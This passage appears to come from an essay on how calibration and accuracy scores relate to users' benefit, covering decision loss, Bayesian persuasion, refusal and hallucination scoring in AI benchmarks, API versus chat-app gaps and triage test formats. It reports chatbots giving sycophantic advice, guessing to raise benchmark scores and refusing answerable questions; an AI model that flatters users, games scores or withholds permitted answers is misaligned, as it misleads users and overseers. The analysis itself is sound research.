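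The same forecasts cause the largest losses for a user who has a safe option. Suppose a user can bet on the event, bet against it, or take a certain 0.61, and a winning bet pays 1. Whether the forecast is 0.4 or 0.6, the better bet seems to be worth 0.6, so a user who trusts the forecasts takes the 0.61. The better bet is actually worth 0.8, so the user gives up 0.19 on average. As the safe payment falls towards 0.6, the loss approaches 0.2, which is the most that anyone whose payoffs are between 0 and 1 can lose by trusting these forecasts.

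Hu and Wu prove that calibration decision loss is always at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE. This is a wide range. Consider two sources, each with an ECE of about 0.1, and a user who gets 1 for correctly predicting whether the event will happen and 0 otherwise:

- One source always gives a forecast just above 50% for an event that happens 40% of the time. The user predicts the event every time and is right 40% of the time, but could have been right 60% of the time. The loss is 0.2, or twice the ECE.
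- The other source's forecasts are spread evenly between 10% and 100%, and each is ten points too high. The user makes the wrong prediction only when the forecast is between 50% and 60%, which is one-ninth of the time. In those cases they are right 45% of the time on average instead of 55%. The loss is 0.1/9, or about 0.011, which is close to the square of the ECE.

These are also the largest losses that the two sources could cause any user with payoffs between 0 and 1, and one is 18 times the other. Users lose only when their threshold falls between the forecast and the true frequency. The first source's errors all affect the same threshold, while only a few of the second source's errors affect any one threshold. An ECE score doesn't show this difference, or whether the errors are at probabilities that matter to a particular group of users. Patients with chest pain, for instance, may have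 thresholds around 1%, and would lose nothing if a source's forecasts of 60% should all have been 80%.

### Estimating the loss from a test

Testers can't reliably estimate calibration decision loss from a sample of forecasts. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using a perfectly calibrated source whose forecasts can take any value between 1/3 and 2/3. If the source gives enough decimal places, no forecast appears twice, so the observed frequency of the event after each forecast is either 0 or 1. Replacing the forecasts with these frequencies would make every one perfect in hindsight. The measured loss is therefore at least 1/9 however many forecasts the testers collect, although the true loss is zero.

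A measure is called actionable if it bounds the swap regret of everyone who trusts the forecasts, and testable if a limited sample gives a good estimate of it. The example proves that no measure can be both when users respond to the exact forecast.

One way around this result is to consider fewer corrections. The cutoff calibration error, which Rossellini and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers only corrections that keep the forecasts in the same order. It is testable, but it can miss losses that a user could avoid only with a correction that changes the order.

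Bairaktari and colleagues instead change what users do. They suppose that people round each forecast before acting on it, so that many different forecasts lead to the same choice and testers can see how often the event follows. Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, works like this:

1. Round each forecast up or down at random to a multiple of some step, so that the average stays the same. With steps of 0.25, a forecast of 0.37 becomes 0.5 with probability 0.48 and 0.25 otherwise.
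2. Find the threshold at which the rounded forecasts cost users most, ignoring gaps small enough to come from the rounding.
3. Choose the step so that the rounding error roughly matches the measured loss.

If the result is 0.02, for example, people who round the forecasts to multiples of 1/64 and then trust them have a swap regret of at most 0.08. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts, and provably no measure with this kind of guarantee can do much better.

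An ordinary binned ECE can also give such a guarantee. If testers round every forecast down to a multiple of 0.1 and calculate the ECE from the rounded forecasts, the swap regret of users who round the same way is at most twice that ECE. But when testers choose the best number of bins for their sample, the error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the cube root of T. In most experimental settings, the new measure varied least from sample to sample. Unlike the cutoff error, it also still tracked swap regret when the best correction changed the order of the forecasts.

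Expecting users to round is a mild assumption, since hardly anyone would treat a 31% risk differently from a 32% risk. The assumption that they then trust the rounded figure and make the best choice based on it is stronger, but every result of this kind depends on it.

Some other measures are easy to estimate but are a poor guide to how well forecasts support decisions. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, describe a source that forecasts a 50.01% chance of rain on the half of days when it stays dry and a 49.99% chance on the half when it rains. Moving every forecast by 0.01 percentage points, to exactly 50%, would make this source perfectly calibrated, so it gets an almost perfect score on a measure based on the distance to the nearest calibrated forecasts. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50% will make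 the wrong choice every day.

Their remedy is to add random noise to the forecasts. If the forecasts are a distance of ε from calibrated ones, the right amount of noise reduces both the ECE and the calibration decision loss to around √ε. With the noise added, the commuter in this example would be right about half the time. Someone who kept a record of the weather could be right every day by doing the opposite of what the original forecasts suggest. The noise makes the forecasts safer to trust but hides this information.

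### Calibration without information

A source can be perfectly calibrated just by stating the base rate every time, like the forecaster who gave every patient a 40% chance of having a disease. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) give an example in which half of all cases have a 30% chance of some outcome and the other half have a 90% chance. One source can tell these cases apart and forecasts 30% or 90%, while another says 60% every time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but a user with a threshold of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.08 with the first source and 0.18 with the second.

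The base-rate source doesn't help a user who already knows the rate, because they would have made the same choice without it, but it can help people who don't know the rate. Someone who thought the chance was 95% and acted every time would have an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so learning that the chance was 60% would reduce their loss by 0.10.

Users of a base-rate source have no swap regret either. They always see 60% and always make the same choice, which is the best one for a 60% chance. Swap regret compares what users get from a set of forecasts with what they could get by using the same forecasts differently. It doesn't compare those forecasts with better ones or with what users already know. Someone who could tell the two kinds of case apart on their own would have an expected loss of 0.08, which would rise to 0.18 if they relied on the base-rate source instead.

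A forecaster can become calibrated without knowing the base rate in advance. Foster and Vohra studied a game in which an opponent decides each day whether it will rain, knowing the forecaster's method and everything that has happened so far. If the method is predictable, the opponent can keep the ECE at 0.5 or more by making the day dry whenever the forecast is above 50% and wet otherwise. But Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who picks each forecast partly at random can bring the expected ECE as close to zero as they like, given enough days. Hu and Wu have since found a method for which the calibration decision loss shrinks almost in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of days. This is faster than is possible for ECE.

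These forecasters use only past forecasts and outcomes. They may have no information about clouds, pressure or the season, and past weather may not help predict tomorrow's. So years of very good calibration don't show that a source has any information about the cases it is forecasting.

### Forecasts designed to persuade

A source that states the base rate is uninformative for everyone. A designer can also make a source informative in a way that serves the designer but does nothing for the user. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge has to convict or acquit a defendant, and thinks that convicting an innocent person is exactly as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which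 tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must report the result honestly.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. The prosecutor's best plan is an investigation that, for every 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The probability of guilt is 0.5 for these 60 and zero for the other 40. At 0.5, the judge has no preference between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts, but the prosecutor could ensure this by raising the probability slightly above 0.5.

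| Investigation | Convictions | Judge is right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0.3 for everyone) | 0% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Prosecutor's choice (0.5 or 0) | 60% | 70% | 0.15 |
| Complete (1 or 0) | 30% | 100% | 0 |

The probabilities are perfectly calibrated in all three rows. The prosecutor's investigation improves the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, entirely through better resolution. But the judge makes as many mistakes as before, because she now convicts 30 innocent people instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones. She knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing, but still has no reason to ignore the result.

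The gap between accuracy and benefit can be much larger. Suppose the judge thinks that convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9. The prosecutor would then choose an investigation that gave a probability of 0.9 for a third of defendants and zero for the rest. The Brier score, where lower is better, would be (1/3) × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.03, a seventh of the score with no investigation. Of every 300 defendants, the judge would convict 100, including 10 who were innocent. She considers those 10 mistakes as bad as acquitting 90 guilty people, which is what she would have done without the investigation, so she gains nothing from the large improvement in accuracy.

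The information can still be useful to other people, such as an employer who would suspend a defendant if the probability of guilt was above 0.2. Without an investigation, the employer suspends everyone, with an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The original investigation, which puts the probability of guilt at either 0.5 or zero, reduces this loss to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A better Brier score reflects gains at some thresholds, but the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce no gain at the judge's threshold.

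Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this result generalizes beyond the example. If the receiver is rational, the sender can achieve any set of credences after the investigation, as long as they average out to the credence the receiver started with. They also show that, with minor exceptions, when the sender's best plan leaves the receiver uncertain, the receiver is indifferent between two actions. In other words, the sender gives just enough information to get the preferred action.

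This depends on the sender and receiver having different aims. A prosecutor who wanted the judge to be right would choose the complete investigation. It also depends on the sender committing to a way of gathering or releasing information and reporting the results honestly, which is realistic in some cases. Schools choose how finely to grade their students, rating agencies choose how to score hospitals, and companies pay for studies whose results would be hard to hide. The company behind a symptom checker could design it to give probabilities just high enough to send people to the company's own clinic.

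The judge is at least no worse off, but she could lose that protection if the prosecutor's probabilities only had to be approximately calibrated. Feng and Tang study a designer who can choose any forecasts with an ECE no higher than a fixed limit, for users who take the forecasts at face value. When the limit is zero, the problem is the same as Kamenica and Gentzkow's.

Suppose the prosecutor is allowed an ECE of 0.05, which many testers would consider quite good. For every 100 defendants, the prosecutor can report a probability of 0.5 for 70 people, of whom 30 are guilty, and zero for the other 30, who are all innocent. The true frequency of guilt among the 70 is about 0.43, which is 0.07 below the reported probability. Averaged over all 100 defendants, the gap is 0.05. The judge convicts all 70 and is right only 60% of the time, 10 percentage points less than if she had heard nothing. Her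 loss of 0.10 is twice the ECE, the most that Hu and Wu's theorem allows.

Feng and Tang also describe the designer's best forecasts when the designer cares only about what the user does. The highest forecasts may be overconfident and the lowest may be underconfident, but the ones in between are perfectly calibrated. They point out that researchers have found similar patterns in neural networks. This doesn't show that anyone designed those networks to persuade, because the same pattern can result from ordinary training.

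Users can sometimes gain when the designer is allowed a small error. In one of Feng and Tang's examples, an outcome is certain in a quarter of cases, has an 85% chance in half of them, and has about a 10% chance in the rest. One of the user's options has a very high payoff but only makes sense if the outcome is certain. That choice would suit the designer too. But for any forecast below 90%, apart from those very close to zero, the user takes a safe option that is worth nothing to the designer. If the forecasts must be perfectly calibrated, the designer therefore gives both the certain cases and the 85% cases a forecast of 90%, which is just high enough for the user to take a third option that is worth something to the designer. The user never learns which cases are certain. If the designer is allowed an ECE of 0.05, they can give the 85% cases a forecast of 90% without mixing in the certain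 cases. The certain cases then get an accurate forecast of 100%, and the user's expected payoff rises from zero to about 2.2. With any larger error, some of the forecasts of 100% would be wrong, which would be disastrous for the user in this example.

The example is contrived, but it shows that when designers have aims of their own, reducing calibration error does not always make users better off.

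A designer can also pursue these aims without knowing all the relevant probabilities. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, consider a sender who must learn from past data. They require only that the forecasts be decision-calibrated, which is less strict than full calibration. Across the cases where forecasts lead a user to take a given action, the average forecast must match the average outcome. In Hu and Wu's example, a user with a threshold of 0.7 never acts, the average forecast is 0.5, and the event happens half the time. The forecasts are therefore decision-calibrated for this user, even though correcting them would reduce the user's loss by 0.05.

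Tang and colleagues prove that users of decision-calibrated forecasts have no swap regret. They also provide an algorithm that searches a given set of predictors for an approximately decision-calibrated one that is close to the best for the sender. The algorithm works like a game between two players. One looks for forecasts that serve the sender, and the other finds the calibration condition those forecasts violate most and increases the penalty for violating it. With a single user, the sender does almost as well as a sender who knew all the probabilities and chose from the same set of predictors.

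In their benign examples, a government agency might want its forecasts of growing conditions to encourage farmers to plant a wider range of crops, and an electricity company might want its warnings to persuade people to save energy. A farmer who followed the agency's forecasts would have little swap regret, and the country might have a more varied food supply. But the farmer might have made more money if the agency had shared everything it knew. Decision calibration ensures that people respond sensibly to the information they receive, but the sender still chooses how much to share.

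### Knowing which tasks to delegate

Calibration can be very valuable when it tells people where a source is reliable. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) considers AI systems that do some tasks very well and fail at others that look similar. In the model, tasks lie along a line. The AI has the correct answers at points scattered randomly along it, and estimates the rest from the nearest known answer on either side. Its expected error is small near a known point and large in the middle of a long gap, but users can't see where the points are.

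Using the AI for a task has a payoff of 1 − (expected squared error / the user's tolerance for error), and not using it has a payoff of zero. The tolerance is higher when mistakes are minor or easy to check. Gans defines a reliability ratio, R, as the user's tolerance divided by the AI's average squared error. A user who knows only that average error has to use the AI for every task or for none. Using it for every task has an average payoff of 1 − 1/R, so it is worthwhile only if R is at least 1.

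Now suppose that the user can see the expected error for each task before deciding whether to delegate it. They will use the AI whenever the error is within their tolerance and otherwise do without. The average payoff is then always positive, however unreliable the AI is overall, because there are always some tasks close to a known point. Gans's formulas give the following average payoffs:

| R | Delegate every task | Delegate only the reliable tasks | Gain over delegating everything | Gain over the better of everything and nothing |
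|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Gans proves that the gain from calibration, compared with delegating everything, always shrinks as R rises, because a more reliable AI leaves fewer tasks to avoid. But nobody with an R of 0.5 would delegate everything, because they would do better without the AI. Compared with what users would otherwise do, the gain from calibration rises until R reaches 1 and then falls, so it is largest for people for whom the AI would be only just good enough to use without calibration.

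Gans also argues that when R is below 1, small improvements to the AI itself are worthless to people who can't tell which tasks it does well, because they still won't use it. The improvements are valuable to people who can tell, because they will have more tasks worth delegating. When R is above 1, improvements are worth less to people who can already avoid the tasks the AI does badly than to people who can't. In that range, calibration and general reliability can partly replace each other.

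R depends on the user as well as the AI. Someone using a chatbot to draft birthday messages may have a high R and gain little from knowing how reliable each answer is, while someone asking it about drug doses may have a low R and might need that information to use it safely. AI systems are becoming more accurate on average, but that doesn't mean calibration is becoming less valuable for everyone, especially if people start using AI for more serious tasks.

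Gans also uses "calibration" to mean more than a low ECE. In the model, a perfectly calibrated user knows the expected error for each task. If an AI system only stated its average accuracy with every answer, its users would still have to delegate everything or nothing. Gans suggests that less precise signals would have intermediate value, and that noisier signals would leave users closer to what they could achieve with the average alone.

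## Which questions an accuracy score counts

The theorems about calibration and decisions start from a question that someone has already chosen, such as whether it will rain or whether a defendant is guilty. The relevance premise is that the questions testers choose to score are the ones that matter to the user. An accuracy score is an average over a list of questions, so a source can score very well even if the answers are no use to anyone.

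### Trivial truths

Sosa imagines someone at the beach who scoops up a handful of sand and counts the grains. Goldman asks who has the 323rd entry in the phone directory of Wichita, Kansas. Anyone who memorized the whole directory would gain a huge number of true beliefs, but hardly anyone would think it was worth the time.

Grimm uses examples like these, including the careless count of dust motes, to argue against the view that a belief is justified if it promotes true belief well. Sosa can use his insulated standards to criticize the count, but Grimm thinks they don't explain the force of the criticism. An assassin should use a rifle rather than a slingshot only if they want to hit the target, but people who learn that one of their beliefs is a mere guess seem to have a reason to reconsider it whether or not they care about the topic.

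Grimm's explanation is that true belief is a common good, like clean water. Someone with a lifetime supply of drinking water doesn't need to drink from a lake, but it would still be wrong for them to tip a barrel of sludge into it, because other people may need the water. Similarly, you may not care whether Hubert Humphrey was an only child, but his biographer might ask you one day. We depend on each other for information and can't predict what others will need, so Grimm thinks we should form beliefs carefully on every topic.

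This seems implausible for someone who will never tell anyone about the dust on their desk. It is much more plausible for a chatbot, because millions of people may ask it about anything. But it only gives the chatbot's developers a reason to take care over every topic. It doesn't imply that every correct answer is worth the same, even though an accuracy score counts them equally.

Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, doubts that our preference for some truths over others shows that inquiry aims at anything besides truth. You would rather learn that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity than learn the distance between two grains of sand, and many philosophers conclude from such examples that inquirers want important truths and not just more truth. But you would also rather learn that Affan has a daughter and a son than only that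 he has a daughter, simply because you would learn more. The sentence about stars may likewise contain more truth than the one about sand. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by the number of swigs, which vary in size. Showing that importance matters separately would require two sentences that contain equal amounts of truth, one of which is better to know.

In *A Puzzle about Epistemic Value and Steps Towards a Solution*, Perrine is sympathetic but points out that the objection doesn't have to compare single sentences. Michael DePaul, for example, compares a scientific theory and its evidence with an equal number of beliefs about simple sums and passing sensations. Perrine suggests that some beliefs have other beliefs as parts, and that a belief with many true parts will often be worth more than a simple one.

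Both replies work better for the sand example than for the phone book example. A complete directory contains a great deal of truth on any measure, and someone could believe all of it as one long conjunction of truths. But a person with a sudden, severe headache would gain far more from learning that such headaches need urgent care.

A natural alternative is Goldman and Alston's view that a truth's significance comes from our interests. Pritchard, in *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, also denies that making truth fundamental means valuing all truths equally. Perrine complains that most philosophers don't explain what makes a truth important. Part of the answer is that a truth matters to a source's users if it would change what they do or satisfy their curiosity. For example, the 323rd entry in the directory matters to someone trying to phone the person it lists.

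If the significance of a question depends on a person's interests, no single score can be right for everyone. Suppose a test has 80 questions about sport and 20 about health. One source gets 76 of the sport questions and 10 of the health questions right, scoring 86%. Another gets 60 and 18 right, scoring 78%. Someone who asks only about health would get correct answers 50% of the time from the source with the higher score and 90% of the time from the other.

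Interests aren't a perfect guide either, because people don't always know what they need to ask. Sosa distinguishes how well someone carries out an inquiry from how well they chose it. One of his examples is an inquiry about a field of blueberries that is superbly carried out but badly chosen. We can imagine someone who spends the summer photographing every bush and learns exactly how many berries there are, but who may have wasted the summer because they neglected everything else in their life.

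Users can make the same kind of mistake. Someone with a sudden headache might ask which painkiller works fastest, and a chatbot could answer this accurately without mentioning that the suddenness is a warning sign. Birch, the chatbot that asks how the pain began, helps users find a better question, but a test with a fixed list of questions doesn't measure that help.

### Sources that seldom answer

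Goldman's early work on social epistemology proposes five standards for judging a practice such as consulting a source:

- Reliability is the share of the resulting beliefs that are true.
- Power is how well the practice helps people find true answers to the questions that interest them.
- Fecundity is how well it produces many true beliefs for many people.
- Speed is how quickly it produces them.
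- Efficiency is how little they cost.

A consultant who sees four patients a day may be reliable and powerful but not very fecund. A test that takes three weeks is too slow for a suspected stroke, however reliable it is.

Reliability and power can differ greatly when a source can decline to answer. Suppose a cautious source answers 5 of a user's 100 questions and gets all 5 right, while a talkative source answers all 100 and gets 80 right. The cautious source is perfectly reliable, but it leaves 95 questions unanswered. If mistakes do little harm, the talkative source is much more useful.

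Testers use the word "accuracy" for both standards. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked the same version of ChatGPT 401 questions from two benchmarks, through its website and through the interface that software developers use. They excluded refusals from their accuracy figures and reported them separately, so those figures measure reliability. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, divides the number of correct answers by the total number of questions, which is closer to power. The cautious source would score 100% by the first method and 5% by the second.

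Encarnación and colleagues also found that ChatGPT often answered a question in one setting after refusing it in another. A test through the developers' interface may therefore be a poor guide to how often ChatGPT refuses questions on the website.

### Why tests reward guessing

A language model can answer "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for that answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that models produce plausible falsehoods like these partly because developers train and select them using tests that reward guessing.

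Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Because a guess has some chance of earning the point, a model maximizes its expected score by always answering. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One admits that it doesn't know the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. The model that guesses scores 64 instead of 60, but it also gives 36 false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of grading. The tenth gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained some errors.

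Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* how judging models by accuracy alone could discourage improvements. They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced wrong answers from 28% to 9%, but also reduced accuracy from 71% to 61%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too. A developer interested only in accuracy would reject the safeguard, though the experiment doesn't show how often developers have made that choice.

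### What a wrong answer costs

Their remedy is to choose a confidence level t and tell the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75 and 9 points when it is 0.9. When t is 0, there is no penalty and the score is ordinary accuracy. With a penalty of 1, the model that abstained still scores 60, but the score of the model that guessed falls to 64 − 36 = 28.

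Choosing t means judging how much wrong answers harm users. Suppose that, compared with no answer, a correct answer makes a user better off by G and a wrong one makes them worse off by C. As with Alice's umbrella, the user's decision threshold for relying on an answer is then C/(G + C), which is the right t for them. Someone who wants to know what an acronym stands for may have a low threshold, while someone checking how many people an elevator can carry needs a much higher one.

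The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. The cautious source scores 5 whatever the penalty. The talkative source scores 80 − 20 = 60 with a penalty of 1, but 80 − 180 = −100 with a penalty of 9. The two scores are equal when the penalty is 3.75, which corresponds to a t of about 0.79.

Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harms, but think this is impractical because harms differ between problems, applications and groups of users. They suggest stating t in each question, even if the value is somewhat arbitrary, and testing whether models adjust. In the 2026 experiment, when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below the zero that a model would get by always answering "I don't know".

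Real users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. How much an "I don't know" hurts users also depends on what they can do next. Users who could find the right answer with a quick search lose a few seconds, while a confident mistake may stop them from searching. Users with no other source lose more when the system doesn't answer. A system could help both groups by giving its best answer with an honest probability, so that each user could apply their own threshold, but a test that scores responses only as right, wrong or abstaining can't reward this.

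### A benchmark that penalizes errors

Artificial Analysis penalises errors in its test of factual knowledge, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Jackson, Keating and colleagues say in that paper that the test's main score reflects how useful a model can be expected to be in real use. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and an abstention counts as zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. That threshold might suit someone settling a bet but not someone choosing a drug dose.

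The penalty changed the order of the leading models earlier in 2026. In standings from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but came third on the penalized score, with 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 26. GPT-5.5's two figures imply that it answered about 37% of the questions incorrectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's accuracy was no higher than 56%, so it was wrong on at most about 23%.

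Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads on both measures, with an accuracy of 79% and a penalized score of 67, so the penalty doesn't change which model ranks first. But the ranking by hallucination rate is different. This rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering partially. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2's scores imply that about 12% of its answers are wrong and another 9% are abstentions or partial answers, which gives a hallucination rate of more than 50%.

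A low hallucination rate isn't enough to make a model useful, because a model that never answered would have a rate of zero. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5% in its overall index of model intelligence. With these weights, a model's score can fall when it answers more questions correctly. Suppose a model answers 80 questions correctly, answers 10 wrongly and declines 10. It answered 10 of the 20 questions it didn't get right, so its hallucination rate is 10/20, and the two components add 8 + 2.5 = 10.5 points to the index. If it then correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, its hallucination rate rises to 10/19 and the total falls slightly, to 10.47, even though no user would be worse off for receiving the extra correct answer.

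Penalties also don't make the questions representative of what people ask. The test covers economically important fields, including health, law and software engineering, but it uses questions selected to be difficult for the best models, which had to answer without search tools. People often ask easier questions and use chatbots that can search the web, so a 12% error rate on this test doesn't mean that 12% of the answers they receive will be wrong.

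### True statements that mislead

A source can mislead people without making any false statements. Suppose researchers have run ten trials of a supplement, and three had favourable results. Each trial has a 60% chance of a favourable result if the supplement works, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. A chatbot accurately describes the three favourable trials and leaves out the other seven. A user who starts with a credence of 0.5 that the supplement works, and who assumes these are the only trials, will raise that credence to 0.89. Seeing all ten results would have lowered it to about 0.14.

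Users who knew how the chatbot selected the trials could allow for that selection, as the judge does with the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. But users usually can't see what a chatbot has left out, and checking each of its statements wouldn't reveal the problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a longer answer as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, so the answer about the supplement wouldn't count as an error.

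They recognize that an answer should be comprehensive as well as accurate, but recommend giving accuracy more weight to reduce hallucination. This makes sense for invented birthdays but could be dangerous for warnings. Suppose a chatbot is 60% confident that a herbal remedy interacts badly with a patient's blood thinner. If t is 0.75, its expected score is higher if it doesn't state that there is an interaction. But the patient might want to avoid the remedy even at a 5% chance of an interaction. It would be much better for the chatbot to say that the two may interact and that the patient should check with a pharmacist.

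Testers can catch some omissions by listing in advance what a good answer must include. HealthBench, an OpenAI test, grades answers in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. Such criteria can require a particular warning, but they can cover only what the physicians know about the case. If a patient doesn't think to mention taking a blood thinner, a chatbot can't give the right warning unless it asks what medicines they take.

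## What users believe, decide and learn from an accurate source

An AI system's correct answer on a test helps people only if the product they use gives them the same answer, and they understand it, believe it and act on it. What they learn also matters if they will later have to manage without the system. The uptake premise is that most of this happens. The theorems about decisions assume an ideal user who reads every forecast correctly and always makes the best choice, so only tests of real products with real people can show whether the premise is true.

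### The tested model and the chat app

Testers usually send their questions to a model through an API, an interface that lets software send text to the model directly. Most people instead use a website or app, where the company adds hidden instructions and other software. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through both the API and the chat interface. They asked each question five times, in a new chat with memory turned off. They turned off web search where they could, and otherwise told the model not to use it.

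All seven systems did worse in the chat app than through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. For GPT-5.4 Thinking the gap was 4.6 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. Answers in the app also varied slightly more from one attempt to the next.

A gap of this size matters little when one source is much better than another. On AA-Omniscience, where the systems scored between about 12% and 63%, the two rankings nearly matched (correlation 0.96). But on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, all seven scored between about 92% and 96%, and the correlation was only 0.11. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored about one point higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but three points lower in the app. So a lead of one or two points through the API is very weak evidence of which app is better.

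The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Someone describes a dispute and asks whether they were in the wrong, and a second version of the story reverses who was to blame. Siding with the writer both times is sycophantic because the writer is to blame in one of the versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this 28 percentage points more often in the app than through the API, so someone who chose it for its API score would have got much more flattering advice than they expected.

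Wang and colleagues couldn't find the cause of the accuracy gap. Adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions hardly changed it, and they couldn't confirm that each company runs exactly the same model in both places. Because they turned off web search, neither score measures what people get when the app can look things up. But a gap of a few points is far too small to explain the result of the trial by Bean and colleagues, in which participants named a relevant condition about 60 points less often than the chatbots did alone.

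### How the format changes a triage score

How testers ask a question can matter more than where they ask it. Researchers have disagreed about this for ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. A team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested its triage, or how well it judges the urgency of a patient's symptoms. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* describes the results as "inconsistent at best". In the most widely reported finding, the chatbot recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies.

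*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) traced this figure to four written cases, two describing an asthma attack and two describing diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The Mount Sinai team ran each case in 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race and gender. Of the 64 answers, 33 weren't urgent enough, and 28 of those were for the asthma cases.

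The chatbot had to answer with a letter, from A for monitoring the symptoms at home to D for going to the emergency department immediately. It also had to rely only on the information in the message and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first tested an asthma case of their own with and without the letters. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models each recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts either way. In an earlier version of their paper, the researchers concluded that natural conversation rescues the models' performance.

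They withdrew that conclusion after giving six models the original team's 60 cases in four formats:

| Format | Answers in the accepted range, all cases | Answers not urgent enough, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, answer by letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style, answer by letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

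This time the models scored worse when they answered freely, but the way the researchers scored those answers explains at least part of the difference. For one ketoacidosis case, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't measure them. Two of the six models tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, converted this advice into a letter and often chose C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A patient who followed the advice and had high ketones would go to the emergency department, as they should.

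Across all cases, 60% of the free answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% included a question for the patient. A test that allows only one message scores the start of a conversation as if it were the final advice.

The answer key is also open to dispute. A physician gave an opinion on 15 of the most contested answers and disagreed with the accepted range for nine of them.

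These results don't rule out a fault in ChatGPT Health, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models through the API and used only one variant of each case in this experiment. In the original data, ChatGPT Health got only one of those four variants wrong, and its other 32 failures were on variants this experiment didn't test. A chatbot whose advice changes with the patient's race or gender has a fault, whatever the format. When the researchers ran all 16 variants, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care for 7 of the asthma variants and 9 of the ketoacidosis variants, while GPT-5.2 recommended it every time.

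*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) recommends that test designers state explicitly whether each question contains all the necessary information, whether there is only one exchange, and whether the test treats the model's answer as the final decision. All three are true of a test built from medical licensing exams, but in a hospital, clinicians collect information gradually and make the decision themselves.

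### How users lose a correct answer

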